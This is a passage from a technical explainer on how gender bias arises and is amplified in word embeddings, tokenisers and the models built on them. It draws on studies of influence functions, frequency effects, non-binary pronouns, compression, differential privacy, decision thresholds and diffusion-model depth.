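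Much of this comes from the training text. English Wikipedia had about 4,500 uses of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze", two pronouns that some non-binary people use, compared with 15 million of "he". Even these counts overstate their use as pronouns, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" mostly a Polish word. So their nearest neighbours in the embedding are letter codes and foreign syllables. "They" is about as common as "she", but it is often plural.

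Where the vectors do carry an association, it is often hostile, which a test using only a list of occupations would miss. Dev and colleagues ran WEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, comparing terms such as "male" and "female" with terms such as "transman" and "genderqueer". The binary terms were more strongly associated with the pleasant words, with an effect size of 0.916, though the exact figure deserves some caution because rare words have less stable vectors. The words nearest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless".

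Contextual models have a related problem. Dev and colleagues gave BERT pairs of sentences in which a possessive pronoun in the first determined the correct pronoun in the second. The sentences used 919 names that are not strongly male or female. BERT ranked the correct pronoun first 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they", and never for "xe" or "ze". The researchers also surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. More than 84% could name possible harms in each of three language tasks, such as a résumé scanner discarding an applicant because it does not recognise their name. The group was small and mostly white, and the researchers present the survey as a first trial of its design.

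They warn against fixing the word lists by adding a single third category, since non-binary people do not share one gender, one set of pronouns or one kind of name. A more modest first step is to count how often the relevant terms occur in the text, check that their nearest neighbours make sense, and report when the vectors are too poor to measure. For "xe" and "ze" in these vectors, a gender score near zero would mean only that the training text contained almost nothing about people who use these pronouns.

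## Separating the text's contribution from the training algorithm's

A gender association in an embedding can come from the text, the training or the score used to measure it. Researchers separate these sources by changing one and keeping the others fixed. For example, they delete documents and retrain with the same settings, or change a setting and retrain on the same text. They also compare the finished vectors with the word counts in the text. All of these methods require the training text, so someone who has only downloaded the vectors cannot use them.

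### Tracing an association to documents

Deleting a newspaper article, retraining the embedding and comparing the scores shows how much that article adds to an association. Testing every article this way in a collection of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 would take a separate training run for each one. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate each article's effect from embeddings trained on the full collection.

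Their method uses GloVe, which trains on a table of co-occurrence counts. The table for the collection is the sum of the tables for its articles, so deleting an article means subtracting its table. GloVe gives word i the vector wᵢ that makes this error as small as possible:

Lᵢ = Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ counts how often word j occurs near word i, uⱼ is the neighbour vector of word j, and bᵢ and cⱼ are constants that GloVe also learns. The weight f grows with the count up to a count of 100, then stays at 1.

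If the counts change only slightly, a statistical technique called influence functions gives the new best vector without retraining:

new wᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ × (new slope − old slope)

Both slopes are slopes of the error Lᵢ at the old vector, one with the new counts and one with the old. Hᵢ measures how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves. In an invented example with one-dimensional vectors, a word occurs 200 times near each of two neighbours, both neighbour vectors are 1 and the constants are 0. The best w is log 200 ≈ 5.30. Deleting an article lowers the first count to 180, which changes the slope by 0.21. Hᵢ is 4, so w falls by 0.21/4 ≈ 0.05. This is half the fall needed to fit the first count alone, because the second count has not changed.

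Applying the formula to every number in the *Times* embedding at once would require a matrix with 86 million rows and columns. Brunet and colleagues therefore treat the neighbour vectors and constants as fixed. This gives each word a separate matrix with 200 rows and columns, and they need these matrices only for the 32 words in the WEAT.

The researchers used a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure the association of science words with male words and arts words with female words. In the *Times* embeddings the effect size was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between random seeds. No single article changed it by much more than half a percent, far too little to detect against that variation, so the researchers checked their estimates of documents' influence on sets of 10 to 10,000 documents. They deleted each set, trained five new embeddings and compared the real change with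 the estimated one. Across two collections and two WEATs, the estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the real results. Deletion changed the score significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated influence and for two of the 36 random sets, the latter being about as many as chance would produce.

Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association, 0.07% of the collection, reversed its direction. The articles also influenced a different algorithm, word2vec. When Brunet and colleagues trained it without the top 10,000 articles, the association's effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary analogies.

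Most of the influential articles make sense. Those that strengthened the association were largely about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries of astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences. Among those that weakened it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". Some of the most influential articles contained only words related to the test's science or arts words, so a search for "physics" near "he" would miss them. A simpler method, which recomputes WEAT from a table of PMI values after each deletion, was also much worse at finding influential documents. In a collection of Simple English Wikipedia articles, deleting the ten documents it picked lowered the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the influence method picked.

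The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because WEAT gives each word in a set the same weight however rare it is, and a few articles can greatly change the vector of a rare word. "Astronomy" was the rarest science word in the *Times* and "hers" the rarest female word, and a large share of the most influential articles contained one or the other. The article that weakened the association most was "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some", and three more about oestrogen were also near the top. A likely reason is that a well-known hormone trial was called HERS, which in lower-case text is indistinguishable from the female test word. A useful check is to leave out the rarest test words and see whether the same articles still have the most influence.

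*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (Silva, Chopra and Gombolay, 2022) extended the approach to skip-gram, which has no table of counts to subtract from, and applied it to 180,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten to make them neutral. In vectors trained on the originals, one of the sentences that weakened the link between men and careers was about a male violinist joining some bluegrass musicians. It did so by tying male words to something else. The most influential sentences in a test of racial associations included definitions of Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, which contain none of the names in that test. The researchers found that the African-American names lay closer to religious words than the European-American names did, so unpleasant words near religious ones affected the score. People reading through the text for racial content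 would probably have passed over both definitions.

### What filtering the text can remove

These results suggest that developers could weaken a stereotype by deleting a small, well-chosen part of the training text. But many of the articles they would delete are accurate and inoffensive. A filter for sexist language would not catch an obituary of a male astronomer, because its effect comes from the number of similar articles.

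The Wikipedia sentences give some idea of what careful editing achieves. Silva and colleagues trained one embedding on the original sentences and another on the editors' neutral versions. From the first embedding to the second, the career association fell from 0.48 to −0.05, but the mathematics association rose from 0.52 to 0.66 and the arts association went from −0.43 to −0.82. Some of these differences may be noise, because this is little text for training an embedding. Still, the editors were correcting how sentences described their subjects, without changing who the subjects were.

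Cruder filters also do harm. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to filter its autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex" as well as slurs, so it can exclude pages of health advice along with abusive ones. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the list removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Filters that delete text an automatic detector scores as highly toxic had a similar effect and could also make the resulting models worse at predicting text.

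Words such as "transwoman" already have poor vectors because they are rare, and a blocklist makes this worse by deleting some of the few ordinary contexts in which they occur. Before using a blocklist, a builder can count how many occurrences of such words it removes and read a sample of the deleted pages.

### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and German, some of the text's contribution comes from grammatical gender. The Spanish word "mesa" ("table") takes the article "la", as does "enfermera" (a female nurse). SGNS therefore moves both words towards the neighbour vector of "la", and "mesa" may get a female score even though there is no gender stereotype about tables. Filtering the text cannot remove this effect, because nearly every sentence that uses the noun also marks its gender.

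An experiment on Swedish isolates the effect of grammatical gender, because Swedish nouns are either "uter" or "neuter" and neither class is male or female. *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (2020) trained a neural network to predict a noun's class from its vector. For neuter nouns, the network was right 81.7% of the time when the embedding had a window of one word, but only 20.6% of the time with a window of five. The best setting used only the word before the noun, which is where Swedish often puts the article. The amount of grammatical information in the vectors therefore depends heavily on the window size. In Spanish or German, scoring objects such as tables and bridges alongside the occupations would show how much of the occupations' scores comes from grammar.

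### Comparing the counts with the vectors

Deleting documents shows which text an association depends on, but not whether training strengthened it. Testing that requires scoring the text on the same scale as the vectors. WEAT allows a rough comparison. Brunet and colleagues computed WEAT scores for 2,000 random groups of words, once from GloVe vectors and once from a table of PMI values for the same *Times* articles. The PMI-based scores explained 72.5% of the variation in the GloVe-based scores.

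Ethayarajh and colleagues made a more exact comparison with RIPA, the projection of a word's vector on the difference between two gender words. If SGNS fitted its table perfectly, the RIPA of a word w for the gender words x and y would be

text score = log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) ) / √(α − csPMI(x, y))

The numerator comes from the counts. The denominator estimates the distance between the vectors of x and y, with csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) and a constant α. The researchers trained SGNS on Wikipedia and averaged both scores over ten pairs such as "man" and "woman". Negative scores are female:

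| | Score in the text | Score in the vectors | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | +0.858 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | +0.795 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | −0.077 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | +0.099 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| 164 words with a gender in their meaning, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

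Training made the female association of "nurse" more than five times as strong. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the text, meaning that it made up a larger share of the words near "she" and similar words than of those near "he" and similar words. Training removed most of this lean. The association of "architect" switched from one gender to the other. On average, SGNS amplified the associations of stereotyped words and of words such as "queen" (p < 0.001 for both), while those of neutral words did not change (p = 0.84). The neutral words were a random sample of words with at least 10,000 occurrences, so SGNS doesn't seem to make the vocabulary as a whole more gendered.

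The comparison depends on several assumptions. The formula for the text score assumes that the neighbour vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the scale to 1 because earlier work suggested a value near 1. They set α to −1 because that made the estimated distances between the gender words closest to the real ones, and they say the true value may differ. An error in either number would change all the text scores by roughly the same factor. Such an error could make "nurse" look more or less amplified than it is, but it could hardly produce a 78% rise for the stereotyped words alongside a 5% fall for the neutral ones.

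The choice of words is a bigger worry, because the 68 stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated from Google News vectors, which were also made with word2vec. The list therefore favours words that get strong associations from this kind of training, and a list of occupations drawn up without looking at any vectors might show a smaller rise. The figures for single words also move up or down by chance, because SGNS does not fit its table exactly, so the average is better evidence than the figure for "nurse".

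### Second-order similarity

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they often occur together, and second-order similarity if they often occur with the same other words. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" may seldom share a sentence, but both appear with words like "city" and "airport", so their vectors are close. This is one of the most useful properties of embeddings, but it also lets a word acquire a gender association from the words it resembles.

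A small invented table shows how. Its first column is a word's association with female words minus its association with male words, and its second is the association with "caring". In this text "paramedic" has no direct link to either gender:

| | Female minus male, in the text | Caring, in the text | Female minus male, one dimension | Caring, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.21 |
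| nanny | 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.21 |
| paramedic | 0 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.24 |

With two dimensions, the vectors can reproduce the table exactly. With one dimension, every row has to lie on the same line through zero, and the line that fits best has the direction (0.62, 0.79). Each row moves to the nearest point on that line. For "paramedic", the dot product with the direction is 2 × 0.79 = 1.58, and 1.58 times the direction is about (0.97, 1.24). One dimension cannot record that "paramedic" is a caring word without being a female one, so the word gets a female association that the text does not contain.

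In this example, "nurse" and "nanny" lose a little of their association, whereas the real "nurse" gained a great deal. The explanation works for the real "nurse" only if the word was more like "paramedic" in Wikipedia, with a modest direct link to female words and neighbours shared with words that are much more strongly female. That is plausible, since its score in the text was below the average for stereotyped words. But Ethayarajh and colleagues offer second-order similarity as an interpretation, and did not test it by training with more or fewer dimensions.

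Rekabsaz and West (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, also argue that second-order similarity brings unrelated concepts into gender scores. They used trained embeddings to reconstruct how often each occupation co-occurs directly with gender words. These direct scores tracked the gender makeup of American jobs more closely than the usual similarity scores. They also showed a more severe bias, particularly towards women in a few occupations, so second-order similarity does not always exaggerate bias. Direct co-occurrence is the safer measure for describing a text when no embedding is needed.

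### Vector length

If too few dimensions cause the amplification, longer vectors should reduce it. Mirzaev and colleagues found lower DirectBias in longer vectors, which seems to fit, but they attribute the drop to cosines shrinking in general. They suggest checking this by projecting long vectors into a smaller space and seeing whether the high scores return.

WEAT's effect size should be less affected, because it divides by the spread of the scores and a general shrinkage cancels out. Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, measured it for two static methods trained on the English Wikipedia, at seven lengths from 20 to 1,000. The word2vec vectors came from CBOW, the variant that predicts a word from its neighbours:

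| | word2vec: mean | word2vec: standard deviation | word2vec: correlation with length | fastText: mean | fastText: standard deviation | fastText: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 1.40 | 0.49 | −0.62 | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.40 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.26 | 0.36 | −0.56 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

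All three word2vec correlations are negative, as expected from second-order similarity. But with only seven lengths, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and the only one that does is for a score that hardly changed. Each length had only one model, so some of the variation is ordinary variation between training runs, although 0.36 and 0.49 are well above the 0.12 to 0.15 that Brunet and colleagues found between seeds of their GloVe models. Rai and Awekar conclude that length changes the scores considerably but in no consistent direction.

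The difference between the two methods is more striking than the effect of length. Trained on the same Wikipedia text, word2vec gave strong stereotypical associations and fastText gave weak ones in the opposite direction. A WEAT score therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the text, and does not by itself measure the stereotypes in Wikipedia. This result is not enough to recommend fastText, because its vectors may carry the same stereotypes in a form that WEAT does not measure.

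Du and colleagues also found that the method matters more than the text, in this case for how reproducible a word's gender score is across random seeds. In their experiments, the choice between SGNS and GloVe explained 18% of the variation in reproducibility, and the choice between three collections of text explained 1%. They used each program's default settings, with a window of 5 words for SGNS and 15 for GloVe, so the 18% includes the effect of window size.

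### Word frequency

Common words score as more male than rare ones, even when nothing in the text explains the difference. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled the words of English Wikipedia and trained SGNS and GloVe on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so any remaining gender association must come from the algorithm or the score. They averaged the scores over five shuffled copies, with each score comparing a word's cosine similarities to eight female and eight male words.

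Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences leaned strongly male in both embeddings. Rare words leaned slightly male in SGNS and female in GloVe. The likely cause is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" 3.5 million times, and that embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other. A score based directly on PMI did not vary clearly with frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

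A shuffled copy of the text is therefore a good control for an audit. If "engineer" gets about the same male score after shuffling, the score is not evidence of how the text portrays engineers. The frequency effect is unlikely to explain why "nurse" became so female in the Wikipedia comparison, because in SGNS the effect leans male. It may have helped move "architect" to the male side, though RIPA does not use cosines and may respond differently to frequency.

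In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, the same group (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) also changed the frequency of "he" while leaving its typical contexts alone. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained. When "he" was rare enough, GloVe scored "war" and "battle" as more female than "hostess", and fastText gave every group of words a female lean. In SGNS, only the scores of frequent words shifted. Two texts can therefore appear to differ in stereotypes when only their shares of male and female pronouns differ.

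### Context window and negative samples

In the same experiments, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues trained SGNS on shuffled text with 36 combinations of settings, including windows of 2, 5 and 10 words and 1, 5 and 15 negative samples. They also removed the 3/4 power that makes frequent words less likely to be drawn as negative samples. The cosine between two words depended on their frequencies in all 36 cases, and no setting consistently reduced the effect.

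This does not settle how the same settings affect stereotypes in real text. If the vectors fitted the PMI table perfectly, the number of negative samples would not change a gender association, but in practice it may have some effect.

The window is harder to reason about, partly because programs weight neighbours differently within a window of the same size. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) explains that in a window of three, a neighbour two places away has a weight of 2/3 in word2vec and 1/2 in GloVe. The Swedish experiment shows that the window can matter a great deal for grammar. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), which uses embeddings of 363 short texts and does not study gender, found that varying the window between 5 and 50 words made no clear difference to results from word2vec but did affect those from direct factorisation of the co-occurrence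 table. None of these experiments measures how the window changes an occupation's gender association, so a builder who wants to rely on a particular window has to test it.

### Tokenisation

Contextual models usually split text into pieces called tokens before training, and each token has a vector. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary is full, so frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found that "he", "she" and their other forms average 1.20 tokens each, while newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" average 1.87. "Him" is one token, but "xem" becomes "x" and "em", so the model has to build the pronoun from pieces that mostly occur in unrelated words.

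The researchers tested four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences that state a person's pronouns and then leave a blank for one. The models chose the right pronoun 73% to 97% of the time for "he", 56% to 76% for "she" and less than 1% for "xe". They also made far more grammatical errors with "xe", such as putting "the" in front of it. Models that made more grammatical errors with a pronoun also tended to choose it less often when it was right, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63.

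Tokenisers split only rare words, so rarity and splitting normally go together. To separate them, Ovalle and colleagues gave each form of "xe" its own token and trained the models further on text that contained the pronoun. The best model then chose the right pronoun 58.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% after further training with the usual tokens. Much of the failure therefore came from the tokeniser, not only from a shortage of examples. Adding tokens for a few pronouns doesn't require a new tokeniser or training from scratch, and in many cases retraining only the table of token vectors was enough.

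## Design choices in the model built on the embedding

Designers who build a model on an embedding, such as a classifier that sorts résumés into suitable and unsuitable, choose the model's size, how long to train it, whether to compress it afterwards and how to turn its scores into decisions. These choices can amplify a gender association, as SGNS can, or reduce it, even if the vectors and training examples stay the same.

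*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) covers 415 papers and finds that researchers often confuse two problems. A model may be less accurate for one group than for another, or its predictions may depend on the group. A résumé classifier could be equally accurate for men and women and still favour men, if its mistakes are accepting unqualified men and rejecting qualified women. Most experiments on design choices measure only one of these problems, so their results are not always comparable.

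### Data and design

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that a model's bias can come from its design as well as its dataset. Everyone in machine learning accepts that the architecture, the loss function and the settings affect accuracy, and she expects them to affect fairness too. Standard training rewards average accuracy. Most datasets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, so a model can do badly on the rare examples and still have a high average. If those examples come largely from one group, such as women in engineering, that group gets most of the extra errors.

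She also argues that repairing a dataset by reweighting it is impractical for large collections of text or images, because builders rarely know in advance which attributes matter or have labels for those attributes and their proxies. Changing a model setting doesn't require such labels, although builders still need some to check whether the change helped women.

The strongest argument against blaming model design is that the trouble starts with the data, because a model can't neglect rare cases that its data don't contain. The magazine Prospect reports that face-analysis models gave better results on darker faces once companies provided better data. The essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes an app for reporting potholes that undercounted them in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones, and no choice of architecture would recover the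 missing reports. Models also sometimes amplify a bias because doing so gives the most accurate predictions that the data allow.

In the experiments on compression and privacy, changing only the model's design changed the disparity, sometimes by a lot, so a model does not simply reflect its data. But the largest losses often fell on groups that were rare in the data. The data seem to strongly influence which groups are at risk, and the design affects how much they lose. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) hold a similar view in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, although their best-known study blamed gender imbalance in medical images for biased diagnostic classifiers.

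### Reporting the likelier answer

Suppose that 67% of the training images labelled "cooking" show women, and that the input contains no information about gender. A classifier that always predicts "woman" is correct 67% of the time. A classifier that predicts "woman" at random in 67% of cases matches the proportions in the data, but is correct only 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 56% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours predicting "woman" for 100% of these images, even though only 67% of them show women.

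Usually the input does contain some information. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what the most accurate possible classifier does when the features of each class follow a bell curve. If p is the share of the larger class and D is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, the classifier predicts the larger class with frequency

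1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With 67% women, the formula gives:

| Distance D between the averages for men and women | Share of predictions that are "woman" |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 70% |

Leino and colleagues call this part of bias amplification unavoidable, because any other decision rule would make more mistakes with the same features. More informative features would reduce this amplification.

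Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure amplification in systems that predict several linked labels at once. They trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, using about 60,000 images of 212 activities. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the cooking images in the training set and in 84% of the model's predictions for new images. "Serving" went from 60% women to 88%, and "tuning" from 88% men to 100%. On average, an activity's lean towards one gender grew by 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points if that gender already had a share of at least 70%. The average was 3.6 points on a second dataset, with 66 kinds of object. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

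Leino's formula gives 84% when D is about 0.75, so an ideal classifier with a fairly weak signal about gender would produce the cooking result. A signal that weak is plausible here, since the model got the activity and a person's or object's role in it right only about 24% of the time. But the model also scores activities and genders jointly, which lets it learn their correlation directly. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a design that scores them separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the amplification was avoidable.

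### Weak features and simple cues

Leino and colleagues also found amplification that an ideal classifier would not produce. They generated artificial data with equal numbers of examples from two classes, so there was no majority to favour. Each class had one reliable feature, and many unreliable features all pointed slightly towards class 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gave the unreliable features too much weight, so the classifier predicted class 1 too often. The effect was largest with 100 training examples and shrank with 500 and 1,000.

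A classifier that takes 300-number word vectors and learns from a few hundred résumés has a similar combination of many features and few examples. If more of the weak features point towards "suitable" for men than for women, the classifier may overuse them. The experiments addressed this by removing weak features that contributed to the skew. In an image network that predicted whether people had labelled a face "attractive", this removed 95% of the bias in the predictions without reducing accuracy, so that bias wasn't necessary for a good classifier.

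Models also tend to learn simple cues first. Li and colleagues describe how a model can use an attribute that correlates with the right answer as a shortcut, instead of learning the intended features. Gender is an obvious candidate for such a shortcut in word vectors, because one direction captures so much of it.

In an invented example, two numbers represent each résumé. Skill is 0.2 for suitable applicants and −0.2 for unsuitable ones, so it always gives the right answer, but on a small scale. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Half of the applicants are suitable, and men make up 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones. A logistic classifier starts with both weights at zero, and its first update adds to each weight the average of

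feature × (label − 0.5)

where the label is 1 for suitable and 0 for unsuitable. This gives skill a weight of 0.1 and gender a weight of 0.3. Gender then moves an applicant's score by 0.3 and skill moves it by only 0.02, so the classifier accepts every man and rejects every woman. It is right 80% of the time, which may look respectable, but it has rejected all the suitable women.

Further training corrects this. The largest errors are now on applicants whose gender predicts the wrong outcome, and correcting them makes the classifier rely more on skill. With a step size of 1, it needs nearly 100 updates before it accepts the suitable women. On the same data, stopping after 20 updates leaves a true-positive-rate gap of 100 percentage points, while stopping after 200 leaves no gap.

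### Length of training and model size

Hooker cites research showing that neural networks learn rare and difficult examples late, and that the learning rate affects what they learn. Stopping early to save time or avoid overfitting can therefore hurt a minority more than the average shows. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) uses relatively long training runs, up to 100 passes through the data, because these gave higher accuracy and lower bias scores.

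Longer training isn't always better, though. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed mathematically how the effect depends on the size of the model. They first had to allow for the fact that one group may simply be harder to predict. They therefore compared a joint model for both groups with separate models trained on each group:

amplification = (gap in error between groups under the joint model) / (gap in error between groups under separate models)

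If the separate models have errors of 0.10 for men and 0.14 for women, and the joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the amplification is 0.08/0.04 = 2. The data account for a gap of 0.04, and joint training doubles it to 0.08. Zhao's measure instead uses the share of predictions rather than their errors.

The theory covers linear models with varying numbers of parameters. It predicts amplification above 1 even when the groups are equally large, if they differ in other ways, such as how the features relate to the right answer. In one set of experiments, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and longer training made this worse until it levelled off. Models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced the gap, and longer training helped. With very short training or a heavy penalty on large weights, the joint model had about the same gap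 as the separate ones.

Joint training does not always hurt the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained image networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, with wrong labels on 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but a model trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because it could learn the shapes from the red digits. The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear model, so a builder can't use it to calculate the right training time for a résumé classifier. It is still a reason to retest training time whenever the model's size changes.

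### Compression

Developers often compress a trained network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested both on a network that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of compression to separate the effect of compression from chance.

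Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The errors changed much more, and unevenly:

| | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.54% |
| Women wrongly called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.32% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.41% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.30% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the 49.54% rise for men and connect it with the rarity of blond men. But that rise amounts to less than half a percentage point, and it is large in relative terms because the starting rate was tiny. The table shows the largest rise in percentage points for blond women, who are far more common in the data. The total error rate rose by almost the same proportion for both genders, 24.49% for men and 24.67% for women. Pruning clearly changed who got which errors, but which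 gender seems worse affected depends on which rate an auditor looks at.

Milder compression changed fewer answers. Storing the weights in 8 bits left accuracy at 94.65% and changed the networks' majority answer for about 400 images, compared with 5,057 for 95% pruning. Removing 30% of the weights changed the majority answer for 555 images, even though accuracy rose very slightly.

The images whose classifications changed disproportionately show people with rare attributes, and even the uncompressed networks classified only about half of these images correctly. Finding them requires only comparing two sets of predictions, so someone without gender labels for a collection of résumés could use the same method to choose which ones to read by hand.

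### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, which makes it harder to extract private data from the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, starts with each example's gradient, which is that example's contribution to a training update. It shortens any gradient longer than a bound S to length S, sums the gradients in the batch, and adds random noise to the sum.

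Rare examples tend to have longer gradients because the model has not yet learned them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this on handwritten digits after cutting the number of training images of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the length of the average gradient was 12 for the "8" and below 3 for the common digits. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 leaves a gradient of length 3 with a third of its influence and one of length 12 with a twelfth. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, so there are also few gradients from 8s to outweigh the noise.

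Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, while DP-SGD reached 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s. Shortening the gradients without adding noise gave 93% on the 8s, as did adding noise without shortening the gradients, so the drop to 77% required both. Larger batches reduced the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee, and longer training did not help.

The same paper tests a text classifier built on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which is close to the résumé case. The classifier learned to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. With or without privacy, it handled the standard tweets almost perfectly, but privacy reduced accuracy much more on the tweets in African-American English. The researchers made the task artificially easy by adding a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets, so the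 size of the drop is weak evidence about real systems. The experiment didn't test gender.

The smaller group doesn't always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which men lost more accuracy than women under private training, although the ordinary model had been less accurate for women. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its analysis, a group's losses depend on its share of the data, but also on how strong its distinguishing features are and how much the training method shortens its gradients.

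Some of the reported gap may also come from training private models badly. In work described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers fine-tuned large vision models with differential privacy and found disparities no larger than in non-private models of comparable accuracy. A builder who needs privacy should therefore tune the private model carefully before concluding that differential privacy causes the gap. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, PATE, which trains a model on the noisy votes of several others, has shown smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. Using a different bound for each group has also reduced the gap, without guaranteeing fairness.

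### Decision thresholds

In the cooking example, when the input is uninformative, a system that reports its probability of "67% woman" each time preserves the proportions in the data. It amplifies the 67% to 100% only when it has to give a single answer.

For a shortlist, the threshold determines how a difference in scores turns into a difference in outcomes. Suppose the scores of suitable men are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.0 and those of suitable women from 0.4 to 0.9:

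| Threshold | Suitable men shortlisted | Suitable women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. An audit at a threshold of 0.4 would find no problem, but an employer with few vacancies might then use 0.9 and shortlist no women.

Zhao and colleagues removed part of the amplification without retraining by changing the decision rule. Their method adjusts the predictions for a set of images together. If the predicted share of women for an activity differs from the share in the training data by more than 5 percentage points, the method slightly lowers the scores of the over-predicted combination of gender and activity, predicts again and repeats. On test images, this cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. The activity model's accuracy fell only from 24.14%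 to 24.01%, so a good part of its amplification had contributed very little to accuracy. However, the method only moves predictions toward the training proportions, which for cooking are still 67% women.

### Evidence from image generators

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make amplification easy to count. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained models of different depths on the same celebrity photographs, 58.32% of them of women, and generated 10,000 images:

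| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% |
| 2, with about as many parameters as the 6-block model | 59.15% |
| 3 | 60.82% |
| 4 | 62.78% |
| 5 | 69.64% |
| 6 | 71.15% |

The enlarged 2-block model is a good control because it shows that parameter count alone doesn't explain the rise. Hakemi and colleagues think deeper models form more abstract representations, which merge neighbouring examples in favour of the majority among them. For example, if 60% of examples are women and each random group of three takes the gender of its majority, the share of women would rise to 65%, and to 72% after a second round. The researchers don't report the range of results across random seeds, but a steady rise over five depths is unlikely to be due to chance.

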